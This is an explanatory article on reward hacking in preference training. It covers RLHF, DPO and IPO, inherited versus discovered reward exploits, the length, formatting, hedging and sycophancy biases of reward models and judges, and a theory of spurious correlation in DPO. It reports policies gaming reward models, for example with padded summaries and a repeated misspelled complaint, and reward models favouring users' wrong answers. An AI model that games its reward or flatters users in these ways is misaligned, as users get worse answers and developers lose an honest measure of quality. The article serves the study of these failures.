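# Reward exploits inherited from preference data and exploits discovered against a live reward model

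## Preference data, reward models, and offline and online training

Most language models in public use have gone through preference training. Human annotators, or an AI model in their place, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers then train the language model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training raises the model's score on a measure of quality built from those choices, but the model can score well without writing any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a behaviour that raises the score this way is a reward exploit.

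*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides an early example of a reward exploit. Models trained at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts came to write longer summaries. The annotators also tended to prefer length. On a set of news summaries, always picking the longer one agreed with their choices 62.4% of the time. That preference is partly fair, since a longer summary can cover more. But the reward model trained on annotators' choices favored length more than people did. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time.

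The other exploit appeared when the team trained a model much harder against an earlier reward model. For posts about a broken fridge, a wish to take up gymnastics and a colleague who watched Netflix all day, the model produced nearly the same misspelled complaint, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something and the writer begs for a change of policy, "pls". At that point, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this complaint, whereas anyone could have predicted the padding by counting words in the annotators' choices.

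### From comparisons to a score

Both exploits come out of the same machinery, which starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses, one that an annotator marked as chosen, $y_w$, and one marked as rejected, $y_l$. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. A pair gives an order and no amounts, so to get a number out of it most methods borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

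$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that annotators pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only differences count: adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. (Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero by making the human-written summaries average to it.)

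A reward model is a network that computes $r$ for any prompt and response. Its designers usually take a copy of the language model, replace the output layer with one that gives a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset. The loss falls as chosen responses pull ahead of rejected ones.

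This loss trains the reward model to predict the annotators' choices, so if they chose partly on length, its score will partly depend on length. This makes the score different from the true reward, meaning the quality the designers want. The loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so the model's scores for any other text are extrapolations.

### Training a policy against the score

The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

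$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues justified the penalty as a way to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model has seen. The usual algorithm for the maximization is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which has the current policy generate responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected in small steps.

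The problem also has an exact solution on paper. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective for that prompt into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So the ideal policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

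The exponential amplifies errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by a single point and scores every other response correctly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a string that would otherwise appear once in a million responses appears about once in fifty. A particular training run may not reach this optimum, because the policy has to generate the string before the reward model can score it.

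### DPO: dropping the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name (DPO), runs the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, and the $Z$ term is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting what is left into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, gives

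$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

where $i$ is $w$ for the chosen response and $l$ for the rejected one. This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the policy's implicit reward. Training now requires only the pairs and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. The original form of the method does not generate or score new responses.

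*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, provided that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches the minimum of its loss. Both conditions are hard to meet with real datasets. If annotators always chose $y$ over $y'$, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows without limit, and the optimal policy gives $y'$ a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. With only a few labels per pair, a preference that 80% of people share can easily look unanimous. The paper's alternative, IPO (identity preference optimization), replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that moves the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, so the policy is still pulled toward the reference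 policy even when the labels are unanimous.

### Two distinctions that get run together

Preference-training methods differ in whether they use a separate reward model and in whether their responses are fixed in advance or generated by the current policy. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides methods by the first difference, calling them "reward-based" or "reward-free". The second difference is between offline training, where the response pairs exist before training starts and never change, and online training, where the policy keeps generating new responses for a reward model or a judge to score. Methods are often sorted into PPO and DPO, but standard PPO uses both a reward model and fresh responses while standard DPO uses neither, so a plain comparison of the two changes both properties at once.

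The other combinations exist as well.

| | Fixed responses (offline) | Fresh responses (online) |
|---|---|---|
| **No separate reward model** | DPO or IPO on annotated pairs | DPO with a prompted language model as judge (Guo and colleagues) |
| **Separate reward model** | DPO or IPO on stored responses that a preference model has ranked | PPO; online DPO; iterative DPO |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop. At every step, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the best and worst as a preference pair, using the DPO loss. Iterative DPO does this in rounds, generating and labeling a batch of responses and training on it before generating the next. It also counts as online, though within a round the responses become outdated as the policy moves away from the version that wrote them.

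The top right cell needs a qualification. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a large language model compare each fresh pair of responses. They class the method as needing no reward model, which is right in the sense that nobody trained one on preference pairs. But the judge is still a live source of scores, and it can have errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

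The source of the responses and the choice of scorer each matter, and experiments have varied them one at a time. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares training on stored and fresh responses, using the same IPO loss and settings for both. Guo and colleagues kept the loss and the fresh responses constant and changed the scorer. Online DPO with a fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with the language-model judge, according to a third model, Gemini Pro. This fits their suspicion that a reward model's judgment would not carry over to new responses as the policy changed, although a single comparison on one family of models cannot rule out other differences between the two scorers as the cause.

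The terminology adds to the confusion. Stiennon and colleagues call their project "offline" because they sent comparisons to annotators in large batches, but they trained the policy with PPO, which is online in the sense used here. Most online methods are only partly online. As *D2PO* (2024) points out, the responses come from the current policy, but the preferences used to train the reward model usually come from a fixed collection gathered earlier. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the offline policy and the online reward model are trained on the same preference pairs. Flaws in those pairs can therefore reach a policy through either offline or online training.

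### Inherited and discovered exploits

Over-optimization occurs when further training improves the measured reward or the loss while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) lists two prevailing explanations for it in RLHF. The first is out-of-distribution scoring, in which online training keeps giving the reward model responses unlike any in its training data, and some poor ones get high scores. The second is spurious correlation, in which the reward model learns to reward a feature that correlated with the annotators' choices but doesn't make responses better.

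Spurious correlation and out-of-distribution scoring are both explanations of reward model errors, and one error can fit both. The Reddit team kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reward model that gives longer summaries higher scores within that range, and still does so at 200 tokens, is relying on a spurious correlation and also scoring out of distribution.

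A more usable way to separate inherited exploits from discovered ones is to ask whether someone could have predicted the exploit from the dataset before any training. An inherited exploit is predictable because the preference pairs already favour the behaviour more than it deserves. Counting how often the behaviour appears in chosen and rejected responses would reveal this, given an independent estimate of quality. A discovered exploit is rare or absent in the pairs, so counting would miss it. It exists because a particular reward model happens to overrate the behaviour, and it is found when a policy generates that behaviour and receives a high score. By this test the overlong summary is inherited, since the pairs already favour longer summaries, even if they contain none as long as the policy's.

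An experiment outside language shows the inherited kind clearly. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent must walk to a goal square. In some of them the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. The researchers trained a reward model on preferences over recorded behaviour and then ran PPO against it. Across five random seeds per task, the results depended mostly on how often the reward model learned to rely on the spurious feature. Someone examining the recordings could have identified the exploit in advance, but not which runs would pick it up. Although PPO is an online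 algorithm, this exploit counts as inherited because the error came from the preference data. An online policy can have both kinds of exploit.

The criterion does not always separate the two kinds of exploit cleanly. An analyst can only tally features that someone has thought of, so a better analyst will reclassify some discovered exploits as inherited. Applying "beyond its worth" also requires judging how much a feature is really worth, which is not easy for length. A single output can also show both kinds of exploit. The "postponees" summaries are long as well as bizarre, and the length, at least, plausibly comes from the annotators' choices.

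This leaves two empirical questions. When a trained model misbehaves, what would show whether its exploit was inherited or discovered? And which class of exploit causes more harm in offline training, and which in online training?

Offline training has no live scores to search, but its errors are not all inherited from the preference data. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by exploiting a reward model also minimizes the DPO loss on the same pairs, so nothing in that loss rules the exploit out. They also show that the DPO loss has other minima, which PPO cannot reach, where the policy puts probability on responses that no pair covers. Moving toward such responses is a third kind of error, offline drift, because it can happen without a live score or a pattern in the labels that favors them.

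## What annotated preferences reward besides quality

Counting wins shows which features a set of preference pairs favors, but not whether it favors them beyond their worth.

### When a correlation is a bias

Suppose annotators' choices depend on the difference in quality between two responses, $\Delta q$, and on the difference in some feature such as length, $\Delta f$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta q + b\,\Delta f)$$

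The bias $b$ is the weight annotators give to length beyond whatever it adds to quality. Even if $b$ is zero, longer responses will win most comparisons in a dataset where thorough answers tend to be longer, so the number of wins can be about the same as with a large $b$.

Statistical controls help a little. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a small network that breaks the difference between two texts into a few readable features) on seven preference datasets. They then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. They did not hold quality constant, so the results are still correlations, as they note. They also point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause annotators' choices.

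Rewriting answers to change one feature, while leaving the rest alone as far as possible, gives stronger evidence of what judges reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with five language models acting as judges. One set of rewrites adds filler, so the longer version is no better. Another cuts answers short, so the longer version is more complete. A judge that only counted words would pick the longer text both times, so a high score on the truncated answers proves little by itself. Claude came closest to separating length from quality, with 96% accuracy on truncated answers and a slight preference against filler.

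Researchers can also compare preferences with an outside standard, such as a rubric. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the winning responses were systematically longer, but preference was associated with lower scores on the safety-critical parts of a rubric. Extra safety therefore can't be why the longer answers won. Rubric scores can also be wrong, though, and a preference that disagrees with them may be the better guide. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then asked practicing lawyers to judge them by pairwise choice and by rubric. The pairwise choices recovered the intended order better than the rubric scores did (0.669 against 0.542 on a measure of pairwise wins).

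### Length

The preference for length in human labels varies a lot in strength. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators clearly favored length, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the effect in its human data as consistent but modest.

People may not prefer longer answers when the content is roughly the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, then rewrite the result back to make the comparison version, so that both texts had gone through the same process. Three paid raters judged each of 100 pairs and chose the longer version 33.7% of the time. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a popular open collection of preference pairs, scored it higher 60.1% of the time.

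Newer reward models can err the other way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the second Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. They collected correct answers to grade-school math problems (about 171 words on average), incorrect answers (about 184), and padded versions of the correct answers (477). An unbiased model should rank the padded and unpadded correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. The table also includes results on hedging and agreement, discussed below.

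| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise (%) | Correct answer wins, padded (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with a user's wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

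DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of equal length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was padded. The same padding lowered the other four models' accuracy by 7 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Some of the loss could also come from clumsy rewriting, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padded versions.

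The same four models look biased toward length on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models, where their scores correlate positively with response length (0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). A model can penalize padding and still score long answers higher on average if the benchmark's long answers tend to be better, so relying on the correlation alone would have led to the wrong correction.

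### Lists and other formatting

Formatting has some of the largest measured effects. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, responses with headings, lists and bold type have a win rate 19 points higher than others of equal length, according to Movva and colleagues. In Community Alignment, whose annotators held conversations about values, answers in prose rather than lists have a win rate 48 points lower. However, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of those annotators prefer paragraphs.

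Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one response had list-style formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The paper treats these labels as human choices, although the collection draws on several datasets. In the rewriting experiment, the reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of cases, and the human raters chose it about as often. So people share this preference when the content stays roughly the same, unlike the preference for padding. Preference data can't settle whether the preference overvalues lists, because that is a judgment about quality. A policy can still learn to overuse lists, and online training can amplify the preference.

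### Hedging, certainty and vagueness

A hedge states doubt openly, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott". A vague answer makes many broad claims and few specific ones, and can sound entirely confident. The evidence on hedging points in a different direction from the evidence on vagueness.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets for hedges and expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". The datasets were WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's summarization feedback, a synthetic instruction set, and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (HH-RLHF). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. The researchers had expected stated certainty to be popular, but it was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators favored plain statements over both hedges and stated certainty.

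These differences are small, but they look much larger in the reward model trained on the four datasets, the DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later tested. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged answers implies that the plain answer should win about 99.7% of the time, which is far from the rate in the human labels. Zhou and colleagues tested only one kind of question, so the gap may be narrower on others.

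Fein and colleagues found the penalty for hedging in all five of their models. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Preferring the direct version of a correct answer might be defensible, because it is more useful than a doubtful one. But the models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, which is hard to defend. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

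The datasets don't all lean the same way, or equally far. These are Movva and colleagues' estimates at equal length:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 |
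| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person and the circumstances | +1 |

Several of these features mix hedging with failure to answer, and annotators have good reason to mark down a response that doesn't answer. PRISM's annotators, who talked with models about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked both evasion and unqualified assertion. Community Alignment's annotators did not mark down answers for being conditional.

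Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness mostly with technical questions about language processing. Their reward models scored the vague version of an answer higher about 61% of the time, far more often than human raters chose it, and language models acting as judges showed a similar preference. The human ratings are weak evidence because the raters were the paper's own authors, who knew what they were testing. Still, the ratings do not support the idea that people reward vague answers.

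The source of the reward models' preference for vagueness is also unclear. In the 2,500 training pairs, vagueness had about the same correlation with the labels as with the human raters' choices, so counting how often vague responses were chosen or rejected would not have predicted the models' preference. The labels did favor jargon. When only one response in a training pair contained it, that response won 54.4% of the time, and the reward models later chose jargon-heavy rewrites in 47.5% of cases, compared with 20.9% for people. If a reward model penalized hedging and rewarded vagueness, a policy could easily avoid being wrong without admitting doubt.

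### Agreement with the user

Researchers use "sycophancy" for both a flattering tone and giving in on facts, and reward models score the two differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tone, using rewrites that mildly validated the user's opinion. Human raters split about evenly on which version they preferred. The reward models favored the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Preference labels from those judges would have rewarded flattery that the human raters did not favor overall.

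Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models defer to users on factual questions by adding a line in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. This filter matters because deferring to the user is reasonable when the model has no better information. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time. When it was right, they favored it between 60% of the time (DeBERTa) and nearly 100% (the AllenAI model). The AllenAI model was also the second most likely to favor a wrong suggestion.

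### Model style and answer order

*One Bias After Another* also reports two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described in this form. The first concerns the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable a response was, per byte, under each of ten models and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the text resembles that model's writing more than the others'. They compared these values with the rewards for 4,800 responses by 24 models.

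The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text resembling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text resembling the older Llama 2 chat models.

Fein and colleagues call this contamination of the reward. That may be too strong, since the measure doesn't control for quality, and text that resembles a newer model's may be better. But DeBERTa's scores rose with resemblance to Llama 2. Reward models that favor different models' styles cannot all be tracking quality, although DeBERTa is weak evidence here because its accuracy on RewardBench2 is 26.4%.

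The second bias concerns the order of the options in a question. Moving the correct choice among positions A to D changed the models' accuracy, and the standard deviation across positions ranged from under 1 point to 28. When the options appeared in a sentence, DeBERTa did better with the correct one last, while the other four models did better with it first. Quality can't explain this, because the correct answer is the same in every position.

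### Correcting a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and response as a vector of activations, $h$. The researchers averaged this vector over examples with a feature, such as padded answers, and over examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$, which they then subtract from new activations:

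$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this deletes everything the model represents along that direction. If the bias lies mostly along one direction, it should disappear and leave the rest of the score intact.

The corrections mostly worked for length and hedging. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the average score penalty for hedging fell to nearly zero. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is also an improvement in a sense, because only its reliance on length had kept accuracy high. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the length, order and hedging corrections combined. Order effects shrank in some models but not in others.

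This method did not correct the bias toward agreeing with the user. On multiple-choice math, the correction raised the AllenAI model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model had got wrong without a suggestion, its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Agreeing because the user is right and agreeing because the user said so apparently share a direction. Style had no single direction that the method could remove.

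The practical gains are modest so far. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a math problem, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and DeBERTa accounted for all of the gain. The paper did not examine how much of each bias a policy picks up in RLHF, so it does not show whether the correction would change a trained model's behaviour.

### Raters, judges and the construction of pairs

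Some of these preferences come from people reading in a hurry. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. It presents this as a risk and does not measure it. People who read carefully may also sincerely prefer lists.

AI judges add biases of their own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judge models with human annotators in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored them about 2 points less. Annotators called some pairs a tie, which comes close to holding quality fixed. When a judge picked a winner in those pairs, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The judges also favored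 whichever response came first. Developers can turn this position bias into noise by shuffling the order, but shuffling doesn't reduce the length bias.

The third source doesn't require a biased rater. Suppose a developer marks every response from a strong model as chosen and every response from a weak one as rejected. Even if all the labels are correct, every habit of the strong model, down to its usual opening phrase, now predicts the label, and no pair shows the habit in a rejected response. Fein and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to model style comes from pairs marked by such habits.

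Less extreme designs also affect the data. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for answers reflecting diverse values, so its responses differ more in subject matter. In that dataset, responses that mention environmental sustainability do 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the model had brought up sustainability unprompted, as in reply to a request for formal outfits. The annotators were right to reject those answers, but a reward model could learn from the rejections to penalize mentions of sustainability even in answers to questions about the environment.

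## How offline training absorbs a correlation

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so any feature that predicts the labels can directly change the policy's probabilities. But the policy doesn't necessarily learn every correlation in the data. If annotators choose longer answers only because those answers tend to be better, a model that can detect quality can fit their choices without also rewarding length. For a simple kind of policy, one can calculate when DPO separates length from quality and when it doesn't.

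### The first step and the resting point

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, do the calculation for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

The vector $\phi$ lists the features. Some are causal, meaning that they make up the quality of the response, and the rest are spurious. No real language model is log-linear in a short list of features, but the assumption makes DPO solvable. Write $\Delta\phi$ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and $\tilde\theta$ for the policy's weights minus the reference policy's. The DPO loss then becomes ordinary logistic regression on feature differences:

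$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi)\big]$$

The gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(1-\sigma(\beta\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi]$. At the start of training $\tilde\theta$ is zero, so every pair has weight $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ is the mean feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. The first step therefore moves $\tilde\theta$ in the direction of $\mu$. If chosen responses are longer on average, the policy starts to favor longer responses from this first step, whatever the reason for the difference in length.

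Later steps correct this to some extent, because pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for less. While the margins are small, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$, and the gradient becomes $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu + \tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta$, where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$ records how the feature differences vary together. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero:

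$$\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ does what multiple regression does. It credits each feature only with the part of its lead that the other features can't account for. With one quality feature and one length feature, both scaled to unit variance and with a correlation of $\rho$, the weight on length is

$$\tilde\theta^\star_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

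where $\mu_s$ is the mean lead of chosen responses in length and $\mu_c$ their mean lead in quality. Moya and colleagues call the first term mean bias and the second correlation leakage. They describe leakage as weight meant for quality that ends up on the spurious feature, which is slightly misleading because the term has a minus sign. If quality and length go together but chosen responses are no longer than rejected ones, the formula gives length a negative weight.

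For example, with $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, if chosen responses lead by 0.05 in quality and 0.04 in length, the resting weights are 0.08 on quality and 0.04 on length. The policy has therefore learned to favor length independently of quality. If the lead in length is only 0.025, the weights become 0.1 and 0. Chosen responses are still longer on average, but at that correlation a 0.05 lead in quality brings a 0.025 lead in length with it, so quality explains all of the extra length.

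### When the two terms cancel

The paper's main theorem is that the resting weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero if $\mu_s$ is nonzero or if spurious and causal features are correlated. An appendix defines "generically" to mean outside a set of cases with measure zero, and the proof allows for the two terms to cancel exactly. The second example above is such a case, and it can arise in an ordinary way, even though the definition makes cancellation sound like a freak coincidence.

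Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights $w$ on the features. Let $d$ be the feature difference between two responses in random order, before anyone has labeled them. The label settles which way round the difference counts, and averaging over labels gives

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(w^\top d/2)\,d\big] \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma\, w$$

Substituting this into the formula for the resting point cancels $\Sigma$ and leaves $\tilde\theta^\star = w/\beta$. If annotators put no weight on length, the trained policy therefore puts no weight on it either, however strongly length and quality are correlated. This result doesn't depend on the small-margin approximation, because logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the weights that generated the labels, as long as the model has the right form.

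So the exceptional set contains every dataset whose annotators judge by quality alone and whose model can represent quality. An effect of exactly zero always has measure zero among possible effects, however often it occurs. The paper itself assumes that annotators judge by quality alone. Under its assumptions, changing a spurious feature while holding quality fixed leaves human preferences unchanged, and the true weight on spurious features is zero. Moya and colleagues correctly point out that their theory needs only the statistics of the feature differences, not the Bradley–Terry model, but this lets $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ take values that Bradley–Terry annotators indifferent to length would never produce. The first example, for instance, results when annotators give length half the weight they give quality, in which case DPO has accurately reproduced their bias and added none of its own.

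In the main linear runs, preferences "depend on the full feature difference", so the simulated annotators directly reward spurious features. In one ablation, the labels depend only on causal features, but the correlation remains. The spurious weight in that ablation overshoots, drifts back down and ends above the predicted value, which the paper attributes to margins too large for the approximation.

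The formula also suggests that a run that stops early keeps some weight on length. Early steps follow $\mu$, which includes a lead in length, and later steps remove that weight. In the second example, gradient descent in very small steps raises the length weight to about 0.019, by which point the quality weight has reached 0.062, and then brings the length weight back to zero. The paper also reports the size of the spurious weights, which can't be negative, so sampling noise alone would leave a positive number after 10,000 pairs.

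Another set of linear runs is harder to explain. According to the listed settings, the labels depend only on causal features and the spurious correlation is 0.75, yet accuracy falls just below chance when the spurious features change sign at test time. A correctly specified logistic regression shouldn't do that. Perhaps the spurious features in those runs carry information about the label that the causal features lack, but the listed settings aren't enough to confirm this.

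### A poor view of quality

Unbiased annotators can still produce a biased policy if the policy measures quality less accurately than they do. In the second example, the annotators care only about quality. Suppose the model's reading of quality contains as much noise as signal. The mean leads stay at 0.05 and 0.025, but the variance of the quality reading doubles, and the resting weights become about 0.043 on quality and 0.029 on length. Length gets two thirds as much weight as the quality reading because it is useful evidence about quality, which the model measures poorly.

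This is probably the more realistic route for language models, since length is much easier to represent than correctness. The paper's nonlinear experiments also seem to test this route. In one, a hidden quality variable determines which of two items is better. A small neural network trains on a scrambled mixture of causal features, which are noisy functions of quality, and spurious ones. The listed settings give one shortcut feature far less noise than the causal features, so it apparently tracks quality better. The researchers then reversed the spurious correlations and measured how often the network still picked the better item. Accuracy was about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing, and stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

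More data doesn't help because it only brings the learned weights closer to their limiting values, which depend on where the pairs come from. Moya and colleagues split the loss at deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks with the number of pairs, and a shift error, which doesn't. If the causal features behave as before, the change in the DPO objective is roughly $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tilde\theta_s^\top(\mu_s^Q - \mu_s^P)$, where $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the new one. This is a fair measure of harm for a model that only ranks pairs, where a spurious weight is harmless until the correlation changes. A policy also generates answers, and a positive weight on length makes them longer even without a shift.

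The third experiment used a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 5,000 made-up hotel comparisons. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. During training, seven other details, including the building's age, lobby size and street number, tracked the hotel's overall value almost perfectly. After DPO, the model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar comparisons, 74% when those details were uninformative and 64% when they pointed to the worse hotel. The labels never depended on lobby size, but it summarized in one number what the model otherwise had to work out from several, so the model again had an easier signal to learn than quality itself.

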